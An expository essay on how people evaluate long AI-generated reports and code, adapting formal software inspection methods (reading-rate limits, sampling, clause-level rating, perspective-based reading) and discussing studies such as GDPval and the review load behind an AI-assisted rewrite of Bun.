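# Role-specialized raters and structured rubrics for evaluating long AI outputs

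## Human review of long AI outputs and formal inspection

A long AI output is AI-generated text or code that nobody can judge in one quick reading, such as a research report, a legal memorandum, a clinical summary or a change to a program that touches dozens of files. The people who evaluate these outputs, called raters, either score them or list their errors. Software engineers faced a similar problem decades earlier, when errors in specifications and programs were far apart in text that took hours to read. They developed formal inspection, in which a small team with set roles reads a document according to a plan, keeps to a speed limit, and records the errors it finds. Michael Fagan described the method in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976, and NASA still keeps written rules for it.

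Developers use human judgments to train models, score them on benchmarks, and check model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. In training, a developer adjusts the model to produce more of what raters preferred, so an error that raters habitually overlook carries no penalty. In benchmarks, raters' verdicts become a model's published score. Developers accept a model judge to the extent that its verdicts match those of people. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found model judges in half of the research papers they read closely. They warn that mistakes in a weak human evaluation carry over into whatever developers build on it.

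Scoring an AI output and finding its defects are different tasks, though both are called evaluation. Scoring means placing the output on a scale or ranking it against another. Finding defects means recording the errors, omissions and unsupported statements that a correct evaluation should catch. A rater can score well but miss defects, for instance by correctly preferring the better of two market reports without noticing that both contain the same wrong growth figure. The reverse also happens, since a list of twelve defects does not determine which report a client would prefer.

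### How researchers evaluate long text now

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that both studied long-form generation and used human raters. The team then sampled 356 from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, confirmed that 284 met both conditions, and coded those by hand against 37 questions. Twenty of the questions ask whether a paper reports a basic fact about its evaluation.

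The survey defines long-form generation as free-form text and excludes translation and code, so it provides no evidence about how people review code. Dialogue systems and summarisation were among the most common tasks, so many of the texts were presumably much shorter than a research report.

| What the paper reports | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| The dimensions rated (accuracy, coherence and so on) | 98% |
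| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | about half |
| Reasons for choosing those dimensions | about half |
| A figure for agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| A power analysis | none |

A power analysis calculates in advance how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, sample sizes in the survey ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. The median number of raters was three. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the twenty basic facts, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention, however brief. These figures cover only what the papers reported. A team may train its raters carefully and leave that out of the paper, so 22% is a lower bound on the share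 of teams that used some form of quality control.

Yes-or-no judgments were the most common form of rating, used in 26% of papers, followed closely by comparisons of two outputs and by rating scales. Raters can complete most such tasks without recording any errors. Human evaluation is also becoming less common. At EMNLP, one of the larger conferences, 55% of long-form papers used human raters in 2023, 67% in 2024 and 41% in 2025, based on counts from Mei and colleagues.

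### Experts grading professional work: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is much more careful work than the typical paper in that survey, and it deals with long outputs. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and journalists. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced for it. People graded a subset of 220 tasks, which take a professional 404 minutes on average.

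Patwardhan and colleagues described the raters in more detail in a later edition, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Each rater had at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and had passed a résumé screen, an AI-assisted interview and a questionnaire about the field. About one in ten applicants passed the screening. Pay started at $40 an hour. Staff monitored how long raters spent on each item and flagged careless work. No author served as a rater.

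A rater saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by models and some by human professionals. The rater ranked the deliverables by how well they met the request and justified the ranking in writing. The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not edit the contents. They concede that a model's style could identify it, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

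Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading took 109 minutes the first time a rater saw a task, a little over a quarter of the time needed to do the work from scratch. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three raters graded each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison was done in a separate sitting, scoring one model would take roughly two thousand hours of expert time.

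Despite this care, GDPval is a scoring exercise. Its closest equivalent to a record of defects is an analysis in which Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to help sort the raters' written justifications by type of failure. They found factual errors in 2.2% to 3.4% of samples, depending on the model, and describe such errors as relatively rare. But the tally includes only errors that a rater noticed and gave as a reason for a preference, so it omits errors that all three raters missed and errors that a rater saw but thought too minor to mention. The actual rate of factual errors could be close to 3% or several times that, and it cannot be determined from this analysis.

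### A formal inspection from planning to follow-up

NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) defines inspection as a technical examination whose purpose is to find and remove defects as early as possible. It applies to plans, requirements and test procedures as well as to code. A team has at least three members and preferably no more than six. The moderator runs the inspection and is responsible for its effectiveness. The document's author takes part, but may not act as moderator or as the reader who presents the text to the others, because authors tend to read what they meant to write. A recorder keeps the list of defects.

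During planning, the moderator first checks that the document is complete, correctly formatted, spell-checked and free of obvious problems. For the last check, NASA suggests a threshold of fewer than one major defect per page. If the document fails, the moderator returns it to its author. Otherwise, the moderator chooses a portion small enough for a meeting of about two hours, picks inspectors who represent the people with a stake in the document, and gives each a checklist or other reading aid. If the material is unfamiliar, the author or another expert briefs the team in an overview.

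In the next stage, preparation, the inspectors read alone. Each one examines the document with the assigned aid, notes possible defects and questions, and sends them to the moderator at least one working day before the meeting. The moderator also learns how long each inspector spent and makes what NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* calls a "go" or "no go" decision, so the meeting does not go ahead if the team has not read the document properly.

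At the meeting, the reader paraphrases the document section by section while the inspectors raise the items they found and decide whether each is a defect. They classify each defect as major (it would defeat a primary objective, endanger safety or seriously affect cost or schedule), minor or clerical. They don't discuss spelling or punctuation unless it obscures the meaning. They also don't discuss solutions, because that takes too much time, but they can do so in an optional "third hour" afterwards.

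The author then reworks the document and must correct every major defect. In the follow-up, the moderator verifies the corrections, checks that they have introduced no new defects, and files a report with the hours spent and the defects found. An organisation can later use these records to work out which inspections were effective. NASA forbids using them to evaluate the people involved and advises keeping managers off the team, because inspectors who fear for a colleague's standing may keep quiet about defects.

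Four techniques shape how an inspector reads. A rate limit caps how many pages or lines a team covers per hour. A perspective is the point of view an inspector reads from, such as a user's or a tester's. A scenario is a written procedure that requires the inspector to produce or check something while reading, for example by drafting test cases from a requirements document. A capped checklist has a small, fixed number of questions that the inspector must answer.

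### Detection rate, false alarms and agreement

Testing whether these methods work requires a document with known defects, because the detection rate is the share of those defects that a rater or team finds. A false alarm is a reported defect that is not real. Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same answer when they judge the same thing.

Suppose a report has twenty sections and an experimenter has hidden one defect in each of sections 3, 7, 9, 14 and 18. Raters A, B and C mark every section as sound or faulty. A marks 3, 7 and 12 as faulty, B marks 3, 7 and 15, and C marks 9, 14 and 16. Each rater finds two of the five defects, a detection rate of 40%, and raises one false alarm.

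A and B give the same verdict on 18 of the 20 sections, or 90%. Some of that is luck, since both call most sections sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater marks 15% of sections as faulty, so two raters who placed their marks at random would agree on 74.5% of sections (0.15² + 0.85²). Kappa for A and B is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

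| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa | Defects the pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 of 20 sections | 0.61 | 2 of 5 |
| A and C | 14 of 20 sections | −0.18 | 4 of 5 |

A and B both missed the defects in sections 9, 14 and 18, although their close agreement makes them look like the reliable pair. A and C agree less often than chance would predict, but together they find twice as many defects as A and B, with the same number of false alarms. Agreement matters for scoring, because a score that depends on who gave it is of little use, but when the aim is to find defects, a second rater who agrees with the first on everything finds no additional ones.

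Mei and colleagues do not treat agreement alone as sufficient evidence of quality, partly because low agreement can come from unclear instructions or honest differences of taste. Agreement figures can also be hard to interpret, as in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for the model's deliverable, 0 for the human one and 0.5 for a tie, and define agreement as one minus the absolute difference between two raters' scores. Agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between an automated grader and the experts. Neither figure is adjusted for chance agreement, which would be 50% if both raters chose by coin toss.

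Patwardhan and colleagues explain that kappa and similar statistics are less suited to ordered scores like GDPval's, although versions of kappa for ordered scores exist. The lack of a correction for chance agreement matters most for weak models. GPT-4o beat the human deliverable in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two raters who each picked GPT-4o's output at random 12.5% of the time would agree in about 78% of comparisons. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' outputs being easier to tell from human work, but part of it may be chance agreement.

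### What changes when a model wrote the text

The inspection rules depend on an author who is present to explain what a passage is for, accept or dispute the findings, and make the repairs. An AI output has no such author. A rater can ask the model to explain its output, but the explanation also needs checking. Some of the rules don't apply because a model has no standing among colleagues to protect, and evaluators often want a count of its defects.

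The nearest precedent in NASA's rules for reviewing AI output is the inspection of code that a tool has generated from a design. NASA recommends inspecting such code, especially where safety depends on it, and also checking whether the design was correct, whether the tool was configured properly, and whether the team has avoided the tool's known faults. This advice applies only partly to language models, because a model can go wrong in a different way each time it runs.

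AI text is also fluent where it is wrong. The entry check in an inspection relies on surface signs such as format, completeness and spelling, and a current model's output will usually pass it even if its facts are wrong. In a human draft, readers may at least take a careless paragraph as a sign to slow down. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in GDPval and stood out for its formatting and slide layout. The Decoder (2025) argued that neat formatting and strong visuals can earn a model points even when the content is no better. Raters may be right to reward layout, since a consultant's slides are supposed to look good, but layout doesn't show whether the numbers on the slides are right. GDPval did not measure how many errors good presentation concealed.

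Then there is the speed of production. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, which works out at four and a half minutes for a task of 404. Reviewing the result took an expert 109 minutes, some 24 times as long as producing it. They estimate the time for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it falls short as

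M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the share of tasks on which the model's deliverable beat the human one. For GPT-5, with w at 39%, this gives about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. Had every deliverable been good enough to use, the professional would still have needed about 113 minutes, nearly all of them for reading. Review time would probably fall with practice, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, but a faster model would hardly change the total.

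## How fast and how much each rater reads

When reviewing takes too long, an evaluator can ask raters to read faster or to read less. In software inspection, the moderator makes both choices for the readers by planning a pace before the team opens the document. The pace determines how much text the team takes on at once.

### Planned rates and the two-hour limit

NASA limits how many pages a team may cover per hour of its inspection meeting. The limit depends on the type of document, and the moderator uses it to work out how much text fits into a two-hour meeting. Title pages and tables of contents don't count toward the limit.

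| Document | Maximum pages per hour | Most that fits into a two-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Software plans and software requirements | 15 | 30 pages |
| Designs | 20 | 40 pages |
| Test plans and test procedures | 20 | 40 pages |
| Source code | 10 | 20 pages |

NASA offers these as starting figures, which a project can replace with rates from its own data. If text remains after about two hours, the moderator stops at a sensible point and schedules another meeting, because NASA considers teams much less effective after that. A 100-page requirements document therefore needs at least four meetings. NASA gives no page rate for the reading each person does alone before the meeting. The moderator must allow enough time for this reading, but NASA warns that if it needs more than a week, the material may be too large or too complex.

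StickyMinds' *Generic Entry and Exit Criteria for Inspection* lists the conditions a document must meet before it enters and leaves an inspection. The plan must state the optimum checking rates (how fast inspectors should read) in advance, and the document can leave only if the average rate was within 20% of the optimum. If the optimum is ten pages an hour, a team that averaged between eight and twelve meets this condition, but a team that averaged fifteen fails it, however few defects it found. The criteria include a note in capitals that waiving this condition is dangerous.

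Skimming can make a document wrongly meet another condition on the list, which allows an estimated 0.3 major defects per page to remain (or three per page at first). The team bases this estimate on the number of defects it found and its usual detection rate. Suppose a team that normally finds 60% of major defects finds six in a ten-page document. It infers that there were ten, so four remain, or 0.4 per page, and the document fails. If the same team skims the document and finds only three, it infers that there were five, so two remain, or 0.2 per page. The document now passes because the team read it badly, which a check on reading speed catches.

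When a team splits a large document, the whole passes only if every part passes. Splitting keeps each session short but puts days between chapters, so the team has to rely on memory to notice that chapter 9 contradicts chapter 2.

### NASA's check of its own limits

NASA's original limits came from inspection records of the early 1990s. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections from the first three years that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used them. Teams found fewer defects per page when meetings went faster, and the drop was steeper for minor defects than for major ones.

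Shull and Seaman (2008) revisited the question in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, using records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres. Some records were incomplete, so each comparison uses only some of them. For the page rate, they compared inspections that kept to the recommended range with those that did not.

| Period | Average defects, within the range | Average defects, outside the range |
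|---|---|---|
| Up to 1994 | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| From 1995 | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |

In the older records, teams that kept to the recommended rate found about twice as many defects. In the newer records, the difference was tiny and could easily be chance (p = 0.5), although 23 inspections are too few to rule out a real effect. Shull and Seaman had reported a benefit for both periods a year earlier. The benefit in the newer records disappeared after they switched to a more suitable statistical test and corrected entries where some centres had given person-hours instead of the length of the meeting. Teams worked outside the recommended range in 78% of the inspections in the table.

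Inspections whose meetings ran past the two-hour limit unexpectedly found more defects, averaging 23.6 against 7.1 for those that kept to it. Only 36 inspections exceeded the limit, and a meeting may run over because there are many defects to discuss. The shorter meetings did find more defects per hour of work, which fits NASA's reason for stopping at two hours. By contrast, teams within the page-rate range found more defects in total and per page, but they spent more hours and found fewer defects per hour. Shull and Seaman concluded that no single set of limits could make inspections both as thorough and as efficient as possible.

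*Analyzing inspection data for heuristic effectiveness* (Shull, Seaman and Diep, 2012) continued the analysis, and its results supported raising the recommended page rate. Yet NASA's 2013 standard cites the same work for its claim that teams find far fewer defects at high page rates. Both can be true if the original limit was stricter than necessary.

The teams in all of these records set their own pace. A team may have gone slowly because the document had many defects to discuss. Careful teams may also read more slowly and find more defects. Nobody assigned reading rates at random, so the records can't separate these explanations.

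*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports experiments on other parts of the process. Changing the size of the team or the number and order of sessions made no significant difference to detection, and much of the variation in the results remained unexplained. If people or documents differ that much for unknown reasons, those differences could be mistaken for an effect of reading speed in NASA's records.

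### A 40-page report at different speeds

The table shows how long it takes to read a 12,000-word research report in full once at several speeds, starting with an ordinary speed for silent reading. The report has 40 pages of 300 words each.

| Pages per hour | Words per minute | Time for the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 240 | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 100 | 2 hours |
| 15 | 75 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
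| 10 | 50 | 4 hours |
| 1 | 5 | 40 hours |

NASA's limits fall in the middle of the table. At ten pages an hour, the report takes two meetings, and a team of four spends 16 person-hours in them, not counting preparation. One page an hour can be reasonable when raters have to verify a text, because they spend most of their time consulting other material. If the report cites 100 sources and a rater spends ten minutes on each, checking the citations takes nearly 17 hours. In 50 minutes, a rater has time to read the whole report but not to check much of it.

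The right reading speed for an AI-written report is uncertain. NASA's figures come from software documents, and a page of requirements may contain more or fewer statements to check than a page of a market report.

### The port of Bun

For code, a rate in lines is more useful than one in pages. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, derives one from a cost model. Slow reading costs labour. Fast reading lets more defects through to testing, where McCann puts the cost of finding and fixing one at 20 hours, compared with 4 hours for a defect that the inspectors find. He assumes that the share of defects found in inspection falls in a straight line as inspectors speed up:

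share found = 1 − m × R

where R is the number of lines per hour of preparation and m is 0.00075. The total cost is lowest when

R = √(D / (T × I × m))

Here D is the ratio of total inspection labour to preparation labour (4), T is the extra hours of work caused by a defect that reaches testing (16), and I is the number of defects per line (0.04). The result is about 91 lines per hour, at which inspectors find 93% of the defects that are eventually found. At 300 lines per hour, McCann's example for teams that don't manage their pace, inspectors find about 78%.

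The straight line comes from past inspections, so it has the same weakness as NASA's comparisons. McCann also used simulated data with the characteristics of a confidential Lockheed Martin project. The rate of 91 lines per hour is not a sharp threshold, since inspections in his example still have a net benefit at any rate between 6 and about 1,300 lines per hour.

A recent case shows what such a rate would mean for AI-written code. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how he had used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the original had 535,496 lines without comments, and the work took 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and acquired Bun in December 2025.)

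At McCann's rate, one person would need about 5,900 hours to read that many lines once, or a little over three years at 1,800 working hours a year. To finish within the 11 days, 67 people would have had to read for eight hours every day. These estimates assume that the Rust version is as long as the Zig original. Sumner says over a million lines were added, which would raise the total to about 11,000 hours. The estimates also leave out meetings, which would multiply the labour by four in McCann's model.

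The least certain assumption is that the translation has as many defects per line as McCann's project. Reviewers can compare a translation with the original, and Bun already had an extensive test suite, so there may be fewer defects and a missed one may do less harm. If the code had a quarter as many defects per line, the best reading rate in McCann's formula would double and the reading time would fall to about 2,900 hours. Even then, no small team could have kept up. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, and a person reading 91 lines per hour would need 14 hours to read one minute's output.

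Sumner divided the work differently. Two separate instances of Claude, told to assume the code was wrong, reviewed every line, and a test suite with a million assertions checked the program's behavior. Sumner tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest. He then spent most of the 11 days reading samples of the output to look for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand.

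### Review load in a company

Sumner planned for automated review from the start, whereas other developers came to rely on it as their workload grew. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. The study uses the company's records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

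The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The additional ones were larger, so the number of lines to read had probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

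An approval without a comment may mean that the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at it. He et al. did not find that quality suffered, since developers did not undo more merged changes or make more repairs. This is a real argument against requiring people to read everything slowly. But those figures include only defects that somebody noticed, and defects in changes from the last few months had little time to surface. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. The company is also unusual because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

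Public code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The share was typically lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people more than a general indifference to AI-written code. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate was below 30%.

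In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that AI-written pull requests had increased the volume they had to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers with high review loads. Developers said that AI reviewers made them faster and better at reviewing, but survey respondents who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. People may turn to these tools because they are already overloaded. In an extreme case, the software company StrongDM forbids human review of code in its instructions to its coding agents.

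Inspection rules would have forced each of these companies to decide how to handle the extra reading, though they would not have reduced the work involved. A team whose load doubles under a fixed maximum reading rate has to add reviewers, hold back changes or state which changes nobody will read. If there is no maximum, reviewers can absorb the increase by reading faster, and the records still show a completed review.

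### Judging clauses and sentences

Raters can keep a slow pace if they read only part of each output. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this for AI-written text. Its raters judged whether summaries were faithful, meaning that every statement in a summary follows from the source document. Some summaries retold science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and others covered biomedical articles from PubMed. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, while the stories were about 5,200 words long.

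Krishna and colleagues compared two methods on the same 120 summaries, with three raters for each. In the usual method, raters give the whole summary one score. In the other, they mark each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score is the percentage of supported clauses. The table shows how much the raters' scores for the same summary differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

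| Summaries | One score for the whole | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Clause-level scores were much closer together, and both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order. This is a clear improvement for scoring but weaker evidence of better defect-finding, because two raters can reach the same percentage without agreeing on a single error. If one rater rejects only the fourth clause of a 20-clause summary and another rejects only the fifteenth, both give it 95%, even though at least one of them has missed an error or raised a false alarm.

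Krishna and colleagues then calculated how the scores would have changed if the raters had judged only some of the clauses. Scores based on a random half had a Kendall correlation of between 0.78 and 0.89 with the full scores. This correlation is the share of pairs of summaries that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, and 0.78 means 89%. Judging only half also increased the spread between raters by 30–40%. For PubMed, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than a single score for the whole summary.

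These correlations probably overstate somewhat how well partial reading works. Krishna and colleagues drew the halves from existing judgments, so each half-score shared some of its judgments with the full score it was compared with. The raters had also worked through the whole summary, whereas a rater who saw only half would know less about the context.

Judging half the clauses saves less than half the time. Nearly all the raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the entire source first. In a separate trial with planted errors, raters took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a document but only 41 seconds per clause overall, because they came to know the source as they went. A shorter assignment would cut the later clauses, which take comparatively little time to judge. The trial also tested highlighting the relevant passages of the source,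 but accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them.

### Which qualities survive the split

Faithfulness suits clause-by-clause judgment because a rater can compare one clause with one passage. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method works for other qualities. Six physicians rated 300 answers to 100 questions that patients had asked on a health platform, with one answer to each question from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. The answers were short, averaging between 106 and 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though some had several paragraphs.

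Three physicians rated each answer. They rated some answers as a whole. For the others, they rated six randomly chosen sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer in view. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement by assuming that every rating category is equally likely by chance. The ranges in the table come from combining the sentence ratings in two ways.

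| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Having raters judge single sentences instead of whole answers improved their agreement on correctness but greatly reduced it on relevance, since a sentence that looks like a digression on its own may be necessary to the whole answer. Agreement on whether the answer communicated risks was poor with both methods, because raters have to think of missing warnings themselves, without any sentence in the answer to point them out.

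The high figure for correctness needs some caution because the physicians considered almost everything correct, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that. If two raters each marked a random 95% of sentences as correct and 5% as incorrect without reading them, they would agree on 90.5% of the sentences. On a three-point scale, this gives a kappa of 0.86.

Rating each sentence separately raised the correctness score of a physician's answers to 0.99, from 0.78 when raters judged each answer whole. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the models' longer, more elaborate answers had looked more correct than the physician's brief ones when judged whole. If they are right, rating by sentence removes part of the advantage that models get from presentation. But nobody had independently established which statements were wrong, so the study cannot show which score was closer to the truth.

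The physicians took 239 seconds per answer when they rated it as a whole and 460 seconds when they rated six sentences. Rating only three sentences took roughly as much time and cost roughly as much as rating the whole answer, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. The physicians also varied less from one another on correctness when they rated three sentences than when they gave the whole answer a single rating.

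These times also provide a check on NASA's rates. The average answer had about 133 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the physicians judging whole answers covered about 25 words a minute. That is half as fast as ten pages an hour, but it includes the time spent reading the question and giving three ratings. At the same pace, a 12,000-word report would take eight hours.

### Errors that a sample misses

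Reading a random sample of pages is a sound way to estimate what share of a report's pages contain errors. If 10% of the pages contain errors, then on average 10% of the pages in a random half will too, and the estimate becomes steadier over many reports. This may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know which of two models writes more accurate reports.

When a reader depends on one particular report, raters who read only part of it can miss serious errors. Page 17 of a 40-page report might contain a fatal error, such as a tenfold overdose, or the market size on page 5 might contradict the one on page 33. Pages 5 and 33 each look fine alone, so the same person has to read both to notice the contradiction.

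| Who reads what | Chance that somebody reads page 17 | Chance that one person reads both page 5 and page 33 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, 10 random pages | 25% | 6% |
| One rater, 20 random pages | 50% | 24% |
| Three raters, 20 random pages each | 88% | 57% |
| Four raters, 10 consecutive pages each | 100% | 0% |
| One rater, all 40 pages | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because raters can read a page and still miss its errors. When four people divide the report, every page gets read, but none of them can notice the contradiction unless they compare the numbers they have seen. Bologna and colleagues mention that their method has a similar weakness, because raters who judge one sentence at a time may miss errors that arise between sentences, for instance in dosages.

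Averages also hide how serious an error is. Krishna and colleagues score each clause and count them all equally, so a misspelt name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. A rubric can weight these errors differently, but it can't account for errors in clauses that nobody read.

Krishna and colleagues warn that partial reading may fail for summaries with very few errors. They did not consider this a problem in 2023 because systems then made so many errors, but it matters more as models improve. If a 40-page report has one bad page, a rater who reads a random half is equally likely to estimate that 5% of the pages are bad or that none are.

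Inspectors use samples too. The exit criteria from StickyMinds allow a document to pass on a 1% sample, less than half a page of a 40-page report, if the estimated number of remaining major defects is low enough. A small sample works better for rejecting a document than for accepting it. Several major defects on one page are a good reason to send the whole report back unread, but a sample can be clean by chance. If a document has 0.3 major defects per page, scattered at random, a four-page sample will contain none about 30% of the time, so even perfect readers would find nothing.

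Evaluators can choose some pages deliberately rather than at random. NASA advises projects that inspect only part of their code to give priority to complex components. The equivalent for a report would be to read every page that contains a dose, a legal deadline or a figure the conclusion depends on, and to sample the rest. The selected pages no longer represent the whole report, so the evaluator has to keep the two groups separate when estimating average quality.

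### Setting a pace or discarding hurried raters

Evaluators of AI outputs often consider time only after the raters have finished. As quality control, they commonly measure how long each rater spent and discard or question work that came back too quickly. OpenAI's staff, for example, monitored the time per item in GDPval. These checks can remove raters who clicked through without reading, but they cannot show whether those raters, or the ones who stayed, would have found more errors at a slower pace.

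A filter of this kind can also remove the wrong people. The raters in the trial by Krishna and colleagues became almost three times as fast once they knew the source document. A fixed minimum time per clause would have flagged their later judgments, even though the speed came from familiarity. A rater who appears slow may just have left the page open.

When the reading rate is controlled, the evaluator sets the pace in advance, as an inspection moderator does. To measure the effect of pace, an experimenter could give raters the same reports with known errors, randomly assign them to read ten or thirty pages an hour, and count the errors found and false alarms in each group. Neither Krishna and colleagues nor Bologna and colleagues did this. Their raters worked at their own speed, so the recorded times show how long the judgments took but not how much an extra hour would have helped.

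Pay also affects how fast raters read. Both teams paid by the hour, and Krishna and colleagues paid for all the time their raters took, even when it exceeded the estimate. Raters paid a fixed sum per report earn less per hour when they slow down, so a rule about pages per hour would have to counteract the incentive to rush.

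## Assigning raters different perspectives

When several raters read the same output, the evaluator has to decide whether they should all look for the same things. Three people with the same instructions may all notice a misquoted price and overlook a missing source. Assigning each rater a different perspective is meant to help the group find more distinct defects than it would with identical assignments.

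In perspective-based reading, a software inspection method, each inspector reads a document as one of the people who will later depend on it. For a requirements document, which describes what a planned program must do, these are usually a designer, a tester and a user. The designer needs enough detail to build from, the tester needs requirements precise enough to test, and the user needs a program that does the job. Each inspector also drafts something that person would produce, such as test cases for the tester.

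### How much three readers can cover

Suppose a document has three equally large classes of defects, such as wrong facts, missing information and contradictions. Three generalists read for everything. Each finds 30% of the defects in every class, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a given defect is 0.7³, so together they find

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

or 66% of the defects. Now suppose three specialists each concentrate on one class, finding 60% of the defects in it but only 10% of those in the other two. Every defect then has one reader who is likely to find it and two who are not, and the team finds

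1 − 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.68

or 68%. The specialists do slightly better as a team, although each of them finds only 27% of all defects on average. Their lead depends on what they notice outside their own class. If that share falls below about 7%, the generalists do better.

| Found in own class | Found in each other class | Average per reader | Found by a team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 66% |
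| 40% | 25% | 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 68% |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 71% |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 27% | 68% |
| 60% | 5% | 23% | 64% |

Mild specialisation adds almost nothing. The team gains more than a few points only if readers become very good at their own class without becoming much worse at the others. Making every reader slightly better helps more. Three generalists who each find 35% instead of 30% would find 73% together, more than the specialists who find 60% in their own class and 15% in the others.

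The formula assumes that readers find defects independently. In practice, some defects are easier for everyone to find than others, so the readers' lists overlap more than the formula predicts. If three generalists all found the same 30% of the defects, the team would find only 30%. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which add up across readers just as real defects do.

### NASA developers in 1994 and 1995

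Basili, Green and colleagues tested the idea on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*). Twelve volunteers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. Each developer first read two requirements documents with the method they normally used at work. Two days later, each learned one of the three perspectives and read two more documents with it.

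One document on each day was generic and the other came from NASA's flight software. The generic documents described a cash machine (17 pages with 29 planted defects) and a parking garage (16 pages with 27). The NASA documents had 15 planted defects each. In the pilot they were 27 pages long, which the developers found too long for one sitting.

Everyone worked alone, and Basili and colleagues formed the teams afterwards by combining three people's lists and counting each defect once. A perspective team had one designer, one tester and one user, while a comparison team had any three people who had used their normal method. They averaged the results of all possible teams so that the comparison didn't depend on a lucky choice of members. To calculate the p-values in the table, they moved people between the groups in every possible way and checked how often chance alone would produce as large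 an advantage.

| Run and documents | One reader, normal method | One reader, perspective | Team, normal method | Team, perspectives | p for teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| Second run, generic | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| Second run, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

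In the second run, perspective teams did better on both types of document. The pilot results were weaker, with practically no difference on the NASA documents. Conditions were also worse in the pilot, where the developers worked at their own desks with the usual interruptions and had no practice document for the NASA material.

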